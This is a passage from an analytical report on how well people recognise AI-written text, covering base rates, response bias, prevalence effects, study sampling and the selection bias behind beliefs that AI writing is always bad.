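Someone who called everything human would also be right 91% of the time here, so a reader with a d′ of 1 gains almost nothing by trying to tell the texts apart. Even a reader with a d′ of 2 would make the fewest errors by letting more than half of the AI texts pass. A low hit rate can therefore be a sensible response to a low base rate, so it doesn't prove that the reader is gullible. The experts had a criterion of about 0.2, close to the best value for the even mix they were judging. If they kept it at a base rate of 9%, they would misjudge 3.7% of texts, compared with 2.4% at the best criterion.

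The two errors are rarely equally bad, however. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. The reader should then say "AI" when the expected cost of wrongly saying "human" is the larger one, and the criterion becomes:

c* = ln[(1 − p)C_F / (p · C_M)] / d′

For a teacher deciding whether to report a student, a false accusation might be ten times as bad as a miss. At a base rate of 9%, a teacher with the experts' d′ of 3.3 should then raise the criterion from 0.7 to 1.4. The hit rate would fall from 83% to about 60%, but only about one in 900 human-written essays would lead to an accusation.

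If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that difference almost exactly offsets the low base rate, and the best criterion is close to 0. This might apply to a moderator who only has to decide which posts deserve a second look. A moderator with a d′ of 0.5 should then flag many posts. This would catch 59% of the AI ones, but about seven of every eight flags would be wrong, which would add to the work of whoever checks them. Two people with the same ability and the same beliefs about the base rate can therefore reasonably give opposite verdicts on the same text if they weigh the two errors differently.

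### One reader, several scores

Overall accuracy depends on the mix as well. It is the average of a reader's performance on AI texts and on human texts, weighted by how many there are of each:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Communication researchers use the same equation for lies. Levine calls it the Park-Levine probability model in *Deception and Deception Detection*, after his work with Hee Sun Park. Most people lean towards believing others, so they judge truths more accurately than lies, and their overall accuracy rises linearly with the share of truths. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied that share in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people, described in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. They found the linear pattern each time, with an average correlation of .61, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

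A reader of AI text who tends to answer "human" should show the same pattern. Suppose such a reader labels 40% of AI texts and 20% of human texts as AI. Their accuracy is 60% when half the texts are by AI, 76% when 9% are, and 41% when 98% are, as in Loth and colleagues' news study. Depending on the mix, a journalist could report the same reader as mediocre, fairly good or worse than chance.

Rearranging the equation shows where this comes from:

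accuracy = (1 − F) + p(H + F − 1)

Each extra percentage point of AI text changes accuracy by H + F − 1 points, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. For a reader with no response bias, H + F is 1, so accuracy is the same at every mix. Russell and colleagues' experts come close to this. They were 95% accurate on an even mix, and their predicted accuracy is 96% when 9% of the texts are AI-written. A large change in accuracy as the mix changes is therefore a sign of bias, although bias has less effect when readers are very good at telling AI text from human text.

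Researchers have long argued about the model. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to the communication researcher Judee Burgoon, holds that the base rate matters because people's bias towards belief makes them insensitive to lies. The opposing theory is that people do respond to whether a speaker is lying. Under the equation, both can be partly right, since people can be sensitive to lies and still be biased towards belief.

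The even mix also hides the effect of suspicion. Levine reports that warning people about possible lies makes them better at judging lies and worse at judging truths, so the gains and losses average out. They do so only because most studies use equal numbers of each, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls "ubiquitous". If a warning raised the hypothetical reader's hit rate from 40% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 30%, accuracy on an even mix would stay at 60%. If only 9% of the texts were AI-written, accuracy would drop from 76% to 68%. A campaign that told everyone to watch out for AI text could therefore look harmless in laboratory studies and still produce many more false accusations outside them.

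### What people do when targets become rare

The Park-Levine calculation assumes that H and F stay fixed while the share of AI text changes. But judges may shift their cut-off as they go along, and psychologists have found shifts in both directions.

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported it in 2005 for visual search. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) summarises a later experiment by Wolfe's group, in which people looked for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage. They missed considerably more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because they had become more reluctant to report a weapon. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes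 a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Some of these misses may be due to haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that the resulting misses are easy to reduce. Lyu and colleagues reply that motor errors have not explained prevalence errors in general. In any case, by the formula for c*, people should be more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, if both kinds of error are equally bad. That reluctance is dangerous at an airport because missing a gun is much worse than opening a suitcase unnecessarily.

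Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began to make blue ones rarer for some participants. Those participants widened the category, calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple, which the researchers call "prevalence-induced concept change". This happened even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, participants narrowed the category.

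In the experiment closest to reading, participants decided which of 240 research proposals an ethics board should allow. After unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A similar shift in judging AI text would make a smaller share of accusations correct. If a reader with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 moved from an even mix of human and AI text to one that was 9% AI, 34% of the reader's accusations would be correct without any shift. Lowering the criterion to −0.3 would reduce that share to 27%, while raising the criterion to the best value of 1.2 would increase the share to 74%.

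Lyu and colleagues largely reconciled the two findings by varying whether participants learned after each dot if they were right. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people with feedback became more reluctant to say "blue" and people without it became more willing, while d′ stayed largely unchanged. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave the same result, except that people who had just done the task with feedback did not widen the category afterwards.

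*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended this to visual search. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets when only 20% of the displays contained one than when 80% did. Without feedback, 98 others showed no reliable change in misses but made more false alarms when targets were rare. Lyu and colleagues mention an exception in fingerprint examiners, who missed more rare matches when they had feedback but, without it, showed neither more misses nor more false alarms.

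### Which effect fits AI text

Most people who suspect a text of being AI-written never find out whether they were right. Concept change therefore seems the better guide to how someone who keeps checking texts, such as a teacher or a moderator, will judge them. If AI essays became rare in a school after it changed its rules, its teachers might start to suspect essays they would earlier have accepted, and conclude that the new rules had achieved little.

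But AI text has mostly been getting more common. If readers responded like the participants in Levari and colleagues' reversed experiment, they would narrow the category and gradually accept texts that they would once have called AI. News reports about the spread of AI text could instead lead readers to call more texts AI, by raising the share they expect. Casual readers may show neither effect, because someone who never asks whether AI wrote a text has no earlier answers to compensate for.

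Authorship also differs from colour because there is a fact about whether a person or a machine wrote an essay. No such fact settles where blue ends, so participants who widened that category were not clearly wrong. People judging authorship can in principle get feedback, and sometimes they do, as when a student confesses or a writer produces drafts. But Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how such occasional feedback affects the cut-off.

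There is little direct evidence on this question. An experiment to answer it would vary the actual or stated share of AI texts and report readers' hits and false alarms separately. The feedback study by Milička and colleagues cannot answer it, because every pair of texts contained exactly one AI text. The study does show that feedback affects how readers judge these texts. Several participants without feedback were wrong nearly every time, probably because they kept using a mistaken strategy, while nobody in the feedback group did this.

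Laubrock varied the stated share of AI texts, but used language models as judges. The prompt said that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were by AI. An ideal judge would multiply the odds that each text was by AI by 16 when the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, because the starting odds rise from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1. Models that had not been trained as assistants shifted by less than this, and most of those that had been shifted by more. So even a judge that takes account of a stated base rate can give it the wrong weight. How human readers would respond is unknown, but the participants who widened their idea of blue even after an explicit warning are a reason to doubt that telling people the share would be enough.

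### Trust in a mixed set

The share of AI text that readers expect can also change what they think of the writer. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked participants to rate how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles, on a scale from 0 to 100. Humans had written all the profiles, so the true share of AI text was zero and only the participants' beliefs about it varied.

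Of the 389 people analyzed in the first experiment, about half believed that the hosts had written all ten profiles, and the rest believed that an AI system had. The average rating was 66.6 in both groups. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which or how many. Participants gave lower ratings to hosts whose profiles they suspected were AI-written. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. The second experiment alone could not show that suspicion caused the distrust, because people may have suspected AI when they already disliked a profile.

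The third experiment addressed this by using profiles that other people had already sorted into AI-like and human-like. Participants who believed that hosts had written every profile trusted the AI-like ones slightly more, by 1.8 points. Those who believed the set was mixed trusted the AI-like profiles less, by 1.3 points without labels, 2.5 points when labels identified the supposed AI profiles, and 3.2 points when participants had to rate each profile's likely authorship before rating the host. Since the effect was larger with labels than without, uncertainty about the author was probably not the cause. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people use authorship to tell hosts apart only when it varies. Some participants also thought that a host who used AI was lazy.

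The evidence is weakest for the unlabelled set, which is the closest to ordinary reading. In that set, the AI-like profiles scored only 0.9 points lower than in the all-human group, and most of the change in the gap between the two kinds of profile came from higher ratings for the human-like ones. The result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for how trusting each participant was. The third experiment also had no group that believed AI had written every profile, so the claim that distrust arises only in a mixed set depends on comparing separate experiments.

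Later researchers have often used the name "Replicant Effect" more loosely. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists reports of it in chats, online dating and email, but defines it as any loss of trust when someone suspects AI, without mentioning a mixed set. The experiments with personal messages seem to contradict the original finding. In those experiments, a separate group learned that AI had definitely written the messages, much like the all-AI group in the first Airbnb experiment, but rated the senders lower. This may be because an apology is more personal than a rental profile. Or the Airbnb participants may have imagined a website that wrote every host's profile, while people who receive an AI-written apology know that others still write their own. In that case, ratings depend on the mix of human and AI writing that readers believe exists in the world, which researchers do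 not control.

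## Which readers and which texts get into a study

Every study of AI text uses a sample of readers and a sample of texts. News reports usually give the number of readers, but a result can also depend heavily on the texts, and studies often use very few.

新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes an experiment at Villanova University with 1,682 readers but only six stories. Human authors wrote three, and an AI system used those to generate the other three. Two headlines from the same month, apparently about this experiment, are much broader: dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) and Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026). With so many readers, the researchers can measure responses to these six stories precisely, but they learn much less about short stories in general, because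 another three pairs might have given a different result.

If both samples are random, the uncertainty of an average result is roughly:

variance of the average = V_R / R + V_T / T + V_E / N

R is the number of readers, T the number of texts (or pairs of texts) and N the number of judgments. V_R measures how much readers differ, V_T how much texts differ, and V_E the remaining variation. Suppose the share of readers who prefer the AI version has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across pairs of stories. With three pairs, the standard error from the choice of stories alone is 10/√3, or about 6 points. Adding readers would not reduce it, because T would still be 3.

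The formula covers only random error. Most researchers take whichever readers they can recruit and choose the texts themselves, so the sample of readers or of texts can also be biased, and a larger sample may have the same bias.

### Five experts and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues used many texts but few readers. They collected 150 human articles of under 1,000 words and had a language model write a counterpart to each, based on its title, subtitle, length and publication. The two versions had the same topic and similar lengths, so readers could not use topic or length to tell whether a person or a model wrote an article. The readers did not know the articles came in pairs. They were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, earned $2 per article and had to explain every verdict in a paragraph.

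Russell and colleagues had five people with different backgrounds judge the first batch of 60 articles. Four of them never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, and did about as well as chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people similar to this reader, and the resulting group of five experts judged all five batches.

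| AI articles in the batch | Experts' average hit rate | Average false-alarm rate | Annotator 3's hit rate | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 93.3% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 1 |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0 |

The five experts stand out partly because they scored high on the first batch, so that batch may exaggerate their ability. Any score is partly luck, and people chosen for a high score tend to do somewhat worse the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. The later batches do not have this problem. The experts' average accuracy was almost 95% on the first batch and 92% on the second, so luck can explain only a little of their success.

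Most of the later decline comes from Annotator 3, since the other four experts still recognised an average of 95% of the o1-pro articles. The majority vote got all but one of those articles right, because it needs only three correct experts out of five. Looking for different things also helped the experts. One noticed that the AI articles kept naming people Emily or Sarah, while another checked whether the quotations sounded natural.

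The choice of human articles also affected the results. Annotator 2 labeled none of the 30 human articles in the first batch as AI-written, but nine of the 30 in the second. The annotator relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial", which human journalists also use.

Russell and colleagues showed that some people can reliably recognise AI articles of this kind, but they did not measure how common such people are. Only the first five readers joined before they began looking for people like their best performer, and one of those five was an expert. If the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of experts would run from about 0.5% to 72%. The four later recruits cannot narrow this range. If a high score was a condition of joining, their high scores are weak evidence of how many other people with the same background would do as well.

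### Larger groups of readers

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected 9,164 judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half written by humans and half by language models. After quality checks they kept 7,943 judgments, or about 16 per text. Readers were right around 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". Accuracy varied with the genre, the model that wrote the text and the reader's personal characteristics, though not with age. Factual and highly structured texts were easier to identify, so the same readers would have scored higher if the sample had contained more of them. Even so, this is probably the best estimate in this report of how well ordinary readers do across many kinds of text.

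The Czech feedback experiment that Milička and colleagues describe in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* used 672 pairs of passages based on a broad collection of Czech writing. Each participant judged 17 pairs drawn at random. The readers were less varied than the texts. Most came from a university laboratory's pool of volunteers and students, and their average age was 24.

Before the test, participants rated on an eight-point scale how often they used AI. Frequency of use had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, with or without feedback (p = .40 and .78), but a moderate effect is still possible. In the group without feedback, the confidence interval includes a difference between the two ends of the scale as large as 50% versus about 73% correct. The most likely difference is only about 3 percentage points, and even the upper limit is far smaller than the gap between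 Russell and colleagues' experts and non-experts.

Loth and colleagues had the largest group of readers among these studies, with 1,054 participants, but almost all their news fragments were AI text. The AI fragments came from six older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They report only 2,318 judgments, although they also write that everyone judged at least five fragments, which would require at least 5,270.

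Loth and colleagues found that people who said they were familiar with fake news identified the source of a text more accurately, with a correlation of .35. They interpret this as an effect of expertise. But when nearly every text is by AI, the participants who answer "machine" most readily are the most accurate, and people familiar with fake news may answer that way because they are more suspicious. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that they are better at telling AI text from human text.

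### Possible reasons for the conflict

Language explains little of the difference between Russell and colleagues' experts and the Czech readers. The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study also read in English, and they did about as badly as the Czech readers who got no feedback. Milička and colleagues expected AI text to be, if anything, easier to recognise in Czech, because language models have less Czech text to learn from.

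Length is a more plausible explanation, since the Czech passages had only about 100 words, but longer texts would not add enough evidence to make up the difference. If each added passage gave equally strong, independent evidence, sensitivity (d′) would grow with the square root of the length. A text eight times as long would then raise the accuracy of a typical Czech reader without feedback from about 54% to 61% on single texts. To match the experts' sensitivity, this reader would need about 30,000 words. The real gain is probably smaller, because writers repeat their habits. The non-experts also read whole articles and did no better than chance, so length probably helps mainly those who know what to look for.

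People sometimes do fairly well with very little text. The journalism magazine CJR asked its readers to distinguish the opening sentences of five news stories from ChatGPT's versions, and the average score across nearly 1,500 responses was 59.87%. But the respondents were volunteers interested in journalism, and with only five sentences, the result depends heavily on which ones the editors picked.

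Pay and effort could explain why scores differ between studies. Russell and colleagues' readers had to justify each verdict in writing, while many of the Czech participants were earning course credits. But Russell and colleagues gave experts and non-experts the same task at the same rate of pay, so pay cannot explain the gap between those two groups. Researchers also remove careless readers. Milička and colleagues excluded 33 of 291 people for failing attention checks, and Kalashnikova and colleagues discarded about 13% of the judgments they collected. The published scores therefore leave out inattentive readers, who are common outside studies.

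The kind of experience people have with AI seems the best explanation. The Czech participants reported how often they used AI for any purpose, whereas the experts used it specifically for writing and editing. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day sees a lot of text they know is AI-written, much as the Czech feedback group did. Familiarity with a particular model seems less important, since three of the four experts who had never used Claude recognised at least 96.7% of its articles.

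However, Russell and colleagues may have chosen the experts partly for their scores, and people who edit for a living may read more closely than others. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same texts to people who often write with AI, people who often use AI but not for writing, and professional editors who do not use AI, recruiting all three groups without a qualifying test.

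### The New York Times quiz

The *New York Times* quiz of March 2026 reportedly had about 86,000 participants, 54% of whom preferred AI writing, but it used only five pairs of texts. Blockchain.News' *NYT Blind Test Finds 54% Prefer AI Writing Over Human* (2026) attributes the participant and preference figures to a post by Kevin Roose, one of the quiz's creators.

People who took the quiz confirm that it asked only for preferences. Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* explains that participants had to say which passage they liked more, not which one was by AI. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, quotes the instruction to choose "regardless of how it may have been written". The 54% therefore doesn't measure how well readers recognise AI text. The quiz's introduction, reproduced in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, also told readers that many people in recent blind tests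 had preferred AI writing, which may have influenced some of their choices.

Some readers tried to identify the AI passages anyway. In the essay *AI and beauty*, Wageman, an English teacher, describes preferring one passage but choosing the other out of suspicion that AI had written the first. Wageman spent the rest of the quiz trying to work out which passages humans had written, and eventually clicked almost at random. Nobody knows how many other participants did the same.

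The journalists left the choice of human passages to an AI model. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to pick a strong piece of existing writing and then to write its own version in its own voice. A post on the forum LessWrong, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, gives the passages and the results for each pair:

| Genre | Source of the human passage | Preferred human | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
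| Fantasy | Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Science writing | Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Historical fiction | Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Poetry | Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

The AI passages averaged 51.2%. Without the Sagan pair, their average falls to 47.8%, which puts the human writers ahead. With 86,000 readers, random error from sampling readers is only about 0.3 points either way. But if the five pairs were a random sample of such comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 41% to 61%. The quiz therefore provides very little evidence about whether readers would prefer AI in another five pairs.

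The results also changed over time. Ludditus, apparently writing earlier, reported AI majorities of 66%, 54%, 69% and 51% in four pairs and a human majority of 52% in the other, an average of 57.6% for AI. If thousands of people had already taken the quiz by then, the drop to 51.2% is too large to be chance. Later participants may have had different tastes, or they may have heard about the quiz and tried harder to choose the human passages. Either way, the result depended partly on when people chose to take the quiz, which is a form of self-selection.

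### How the choice of texts affects the result

Using famous authors seems to make a comparison harder for AI, but some readers will recognise the passage, so for them the test is no longer blind. Mleddy thought that any reader of modern American poetry would immediately recognise one of the quiz's passages. Famous writing can also be difficult, and readers may take difficulty as a sign of AI.

In the Czech experiment, participants said which passage in each pair was easier to read and then which one a human had written. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the reader had found the human passage easier. People apparently assumed that the more readable passage was the human one, although asking about readability first may have encouraged this. Readers who assume this will therefore look skilled if the researcher picks plain human writing, and may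 score below chance if the researcher picks dense poetry.

The instructions given to the AI model also matter. CJR's editors asked ChatGPT for a single sentence in the style of a particular news site, with no further guidance. For their last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they used, turned the lists into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone who followed it. Four of the five experts still recognised at least 86.7% of these articles, but they were less confident. Most people who use AI to write probably take less trouble than Russell and colleagues did, though a few may take more.

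Wageman summarises a study in which the result depended on both the readers and how the AI text was made. Creative writing students and AI models imitated the same well-known authors. Ordinary college students preferred the AI versions throughout. Readers who studied creative writing preferred the human versions when the model had only received instructions, but preferred the AI versions after the model had been trained further on an author's work. Wageman doubts that this was a fair test of human writing, since the students had to imitate someone else instead of using their own style.

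Researchers may also screen the AI texts before showing them to participants. Loth and colleagues checked theirs for factual consistency, so that participants would judge the style rather than look for invented facts. This is sensible for a study of style, but it removes one of the clues people have in ordinary reading.

Picking the best of several outputs can have a much larger effect. Suppose a reader finds unselected AI texts one standard deviation more AI-like than human texts, on average, and correctly judges 69% of an even mix of the two. If the researcher instead generates five versions of every AI text and keeps the least AI-like, their average falls by about 1.2 standard deviations. The AI texts then seem slightly more human than the human texts, although neither the model nor the reader has changed. An unlucky choice of human texts could have a similar effect.

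The mix of styles in a test can affect its result even when nobody tries to select the best pieces. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports that in an online test of AI pictures, AI made 60% of the ten most popular pictures, but only 40% once the Impressionist ones were removed.

Short excerpts probably favour AI. The passages in the *New York Times* quiz were at most about 75 words long, and FlowingData notes that passages this short do not require sustained coherence. The human passages also came from longer works and lost their context, while Claude wrote its versions to be read alone. A reader who prefers a paragraph by Claude to one from *Wolf Hall* might not want to read a whole novel by Claude.

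The choice of model also limits the results. Many of the texts in these studies came from GPT-4o or older models, and the quiz used Claude Opus 4.5. The newest models in the human experiments described so far are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose chat messages people recognised fairly well in Laubrock's study. Developers have since released stronger models, whose writing may be harder or easier to recognise.

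### Writers who expect a detector

Outside experiments, people can edit or discard AI text before anyone else reads it. A student who expects the teacher to run a detection program may rewrite a chatbot's essay or not use it. Daniel Tabach's 2026 experiment, *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested whether warning writers that their text may be checked for AI affects how human the writing seems.

Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work and could use a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for help. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their work, and nine did not. The notice mentioned no penalty and gave no advice on how to avoid detection. The warned writers exchanged more messages with the chatbot and spent longer on the task, but most people in both groups handed in text that closely matched one of the chatbot's replies.

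Then 251 judges compared pairs of these pieces, one from each group, and picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54.1% of the time. Tabach calculates that chance would produce a result this far from 50% only about once in 4,000 experiments. But that calculation treats the 1,999 judgments as independent, although they all concern the same 41 pieces by 21 writers. Individual pieces were chosen as human anywhere from 30% to 77% of the time, so the result depended heavily on which writers happened to be in each group.

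One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked this person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, judges picked the warned group's pieces as human 52.1% of the time, so this writer accounts for about half of the effect. Tabach argues that the rest is real because most warned pieces were above 50% and most unwarned ones were below it. That is some evidence, but with so few writers the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

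Leaving this writer out also changes what the study measures. The two pieces are human writing, so they do not belong in a test of whether a warning makes people better at disguising AI text. They do belong in a study meant to predict what a teacher will receive after announcing that the school uses a detection program, since some students will respond by writing their essays themselves.

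## Why the AI text people notice is not a fair sample

Most people judge AI text by the examples they have recognised. That sample leaves out every AI text they took for human writing.

Sceptics call the resulting mistake the toupee fallacy, after someone who has never seen a realistic toupee and so says that they all look fake. A convincing toupee passes for hair, so that person never counts it. The RationalWiki entry *Toupée fallacy* traces the name to at least 2006, when it came up in a podcast quiz question. Reed (2012), in *Passability And The Toupée Fallacy*, applied it to the belief that trans people are always recognisable, which people can hold only because they don't realise how many trans people they have met. Rempe-Hiam (2026), in the student newspaper column *Hey Professors, AI Is Wearing a Good Toupée*, applied it to professors who promise to catch every AI essay, arguing that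 professors think all AI essays are bad because they catch only the bad ones.

### The argument

In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, an editor advised people not to let language models write for them, because attentive readers will know and think less of the author. The editor stops reading at the first hint of AI, for two reasons. Clear prose used to be a sign that the writer had thought an idea through, but a language model can write clearly about a vague idea. The editor also finds AI prose tedious, with too much framing and too many lists.

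A commenter objected to the claim that readers will know, arguing that everyday experience could hardly ever correct it. The argument has four premises:

1. Readers recognise AI text by its faults, or by habits of style that they associate with bad writing.
2. They count any AI text they fail to recognise as human.
3. They count human text with the same faults as AI.
4. They rarely find out later who wrote a text.

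If all four hold, a reader's experience will seem to confirm both "I can always tell" and "AI writing is always bad", whether or not either is true. The reader assumes a person wrote any good AI text, so it cannot count against these beliefs. Bad human text even seems to support them, because the reader mistakes it for AI writing.

The commenter compared this to an old dispute about MP3s, or compressed music files. Many listeners were certain they could hear the difference between an MP3 and an uncompressed recording, and with poor MP3s they could. When they heard nothing wrong, they assumed the file was uncompressed, so they never learned that good MP3s had fooled them. In the same way, a reader's belief about AI text is tested only when they form an opinion of a text and then learn who wrote it. The commenter thought this happened so rarely that blind tests were almost the only useful evidence.

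The belief that AI writing is always bad depends on a connection between how easy AI text is to spot and how good it is. The belief "I can always tell" can survive without that connection, because even a reader who labelled texts at random would know of no mistakes if they never learned the answers.

### How large the bias can be

Give every AI text a quality score, Q, and let n(Q) be the chance that a reader notices that a text of that quality is by AI. The average quality of the AI texts the reader notices is then:

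E[Q | noticed] = E[Q] + Cov(Q, n(Q)) / E[n(Q)]

E[Q] is the average quality of all AI texts, and E[n(Q)] is the reader's hit rate. The covariance, Cov, is negative if the reader notices bad texts more often than good ones and positive in the reverse case.

To derive the formula, we weight each text by its chance of being noticed, which gives an average of E[Q · n(Q)] / E[n(Q)]. By the definition of covariance, the numerator equals E[Q] · E[n(Q)] + Cov(Q, n(Q)). Dividing by E[n(Q)] gives the result.

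If a reader's chance of noticing an AI text is unrelated to its quality, the covariance between the two is zero and the noticed texts are a fair sample of AI text, however few they are. There is also no bias if the reader notices every AI text. Otherwise, a given covariance distorts the average quality more when the hit rate is lower.

Suppose someone reads 1,000 texts, of which 200 are by AI. Of the AI texts, 60% are poor, compared with 30% of the human ones. The reader is much more likely to say "AI" when a text is poor:

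| Texts | Number | Chance that the reader says "AI" | Called AI | Called human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor AI | 120 | 80% | 96 | 24 |
| Good AI | 80 | 20% | 16 | 64 |
| Poor human | 240 | 20% | 48 | 192 |
| Good human | 560 | 2% | 11 | 549 |

The reader calls 171 texts AI, and 144 of them (84%) are poor. Of the 829 texts the reader calls human, 216 (26%) are poor. The gap between these two groups is 58 percentage points, but the true gap between AI and human text in this example is 30 points, with AI text worse.

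If a good text scores 1 and a poor one 0, the average for all AI texts is 0.4, the hit rate is 0.56 and the covariance is −0.144. The formula then gives an average of 0.4 − 0.144/0.56, or 0.14, for noticed AI texts, so only 14% of them are good. The formula leaves out the 59 human texts that the reader wrongly called AI. But 81% of those are also poor, so they fit the reader's idea of AI writing and give the reader no reason to question it.

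This reader is fairly skilled, with an accuracy of 85% and a d′ of about 1.6. Even so, about a third of the texts the reader flags as AI were written by people, and 88 AI texts go unnoticed. The reader sees no sign of either error.

A reader with the same habits would get a similar impression even if AI wrote much better. If 30% of AI texts were poor, the same share as for human texts, the reader would still find 71% of the texts they took for AI poor, compared with 24% of those they took for human. If only 10% of AI texts were poor, the figures would be 58% and 22%, and the reader would still conclude that AI writes worse than people, even though it wrote better.

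Someone who stops reading at the first hint of AI, as the editor does, learns even less. In the original example, 27 of the texts called AI are good, and this reader would probably never find that out.

### Do readers go by quality?

The size of the bias therefore depends on how closely suspicion follows quality. Dibia's Amazon reviews provide some evidence that the two are linked. Reviewers who alleged AI authorship complained more than other critical reviewers about shallow content (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation (by 0.78). However, all these reviewers gave the book three stars or fewer, so the sample excludes any readers who suspected AI but enjoyed the book. Some reviewers may also have judged the content more harshly because they already suspected AI.

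Suspicion also depended on the book's subject. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also alleged AI authorship when the book was in a category about AI, compared with 4.4% for books on history, self-help and gardening. Readers of books about AI may have suspected AI authorship more readily because they were already thinking about AI. They may also have been right more often, since those books could well contain more AI text.

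In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons people give for suspecting AI. They collected 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI text, about half of which included a reason, and surveyed 74 high-school and university students in Vermont. The editors often complained of a promotional or overenthusiastic tone, while the students complained of writing that was neutral, unemotional and without opinions.

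Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting, such as enthusiasm in an encyclopedia or studied neutrality in a chat between friends. If they are right, AI text that suits its setting tends to escape notice, and people disproportionately remember examples that don't. The study did not test whether people's suspicions were correct, so it is evidence only of what makes them suspicious.

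Other cues have little to do with quality, or are even signs of good writing. One of Russell and colleagues' experts noticed that AI articles kept naming people Emily or Sarah, which does not make an article bad. Dibia points out that those experts also treated perfect grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the Amazon reviewers cited bad grammar. A reader who relies on perfect grammar will notice AI texts that are, on average, more grammatical than AI text in general. One of the Vermont students also said that people become suspicious when writing is too good.

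Misjudging authorship is not enough to make AI text look worse than it is. If a reader's errors are unrelated to quality, they make the gap between AI and human text look smaller. Suppose the reader in the example had the same hit rate (56%) and false-alarm rate (7.4%) for good and poor texts. Each group would then contain some texts that belonged in the other, so about 50% of the texts called AI would be poor, compared with 33% of those called human. The true figures are 60% for AI texts and 30% for human texts.

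A reader who identifies AI text only by its stock phrases may still end up with a sample of bad writing, because stock phrases and bad writing can both result from a lack of effort. Someone who posts a chatbot's first answer leaves in the stock phrases and the weak arguments, while a careful editor may remove both. Some readers also find the phrases so irritating that they count any text containing them as bad.

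Readers who recognise AI text by its style can still find some of it worth reading if they keep going. *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere*, another LessWrong post, reports that its author comes across several cases of AI style nearly every day and considers most of them easy to detect. Yet of four LessWrong posts from 2026 that seemed to be in this style, the author found at least two valuable and sincere.

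The same author doubts that people have merely adopted AI phrases in their own writing, partly because most writing seems either very AI-like or not AI-like at all. Selection could also produce that impression, if readers count mildly AI-like texts as human and forget them. The author acknowledges the general problem in a footnote: "I can only detect what I can detect."

### How often the truth comes out

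Readers sometimes mistake human text for AI text. A commenter on that post reported the same reaction to professional non-fiction from a decade or more ago. In Dibia's sample, one reviewer in 2024 accused a book from 2018 of being mostly AI-generated, and another in 2025 compared a book from 2019 to text copied from ChatGPT. We can tell from the publication dates that both reviewers were wrong. Most of the other accused books are recent enough to contain AI text, so nobody can check those accusations this way, and the true number of false ones may be much higher.

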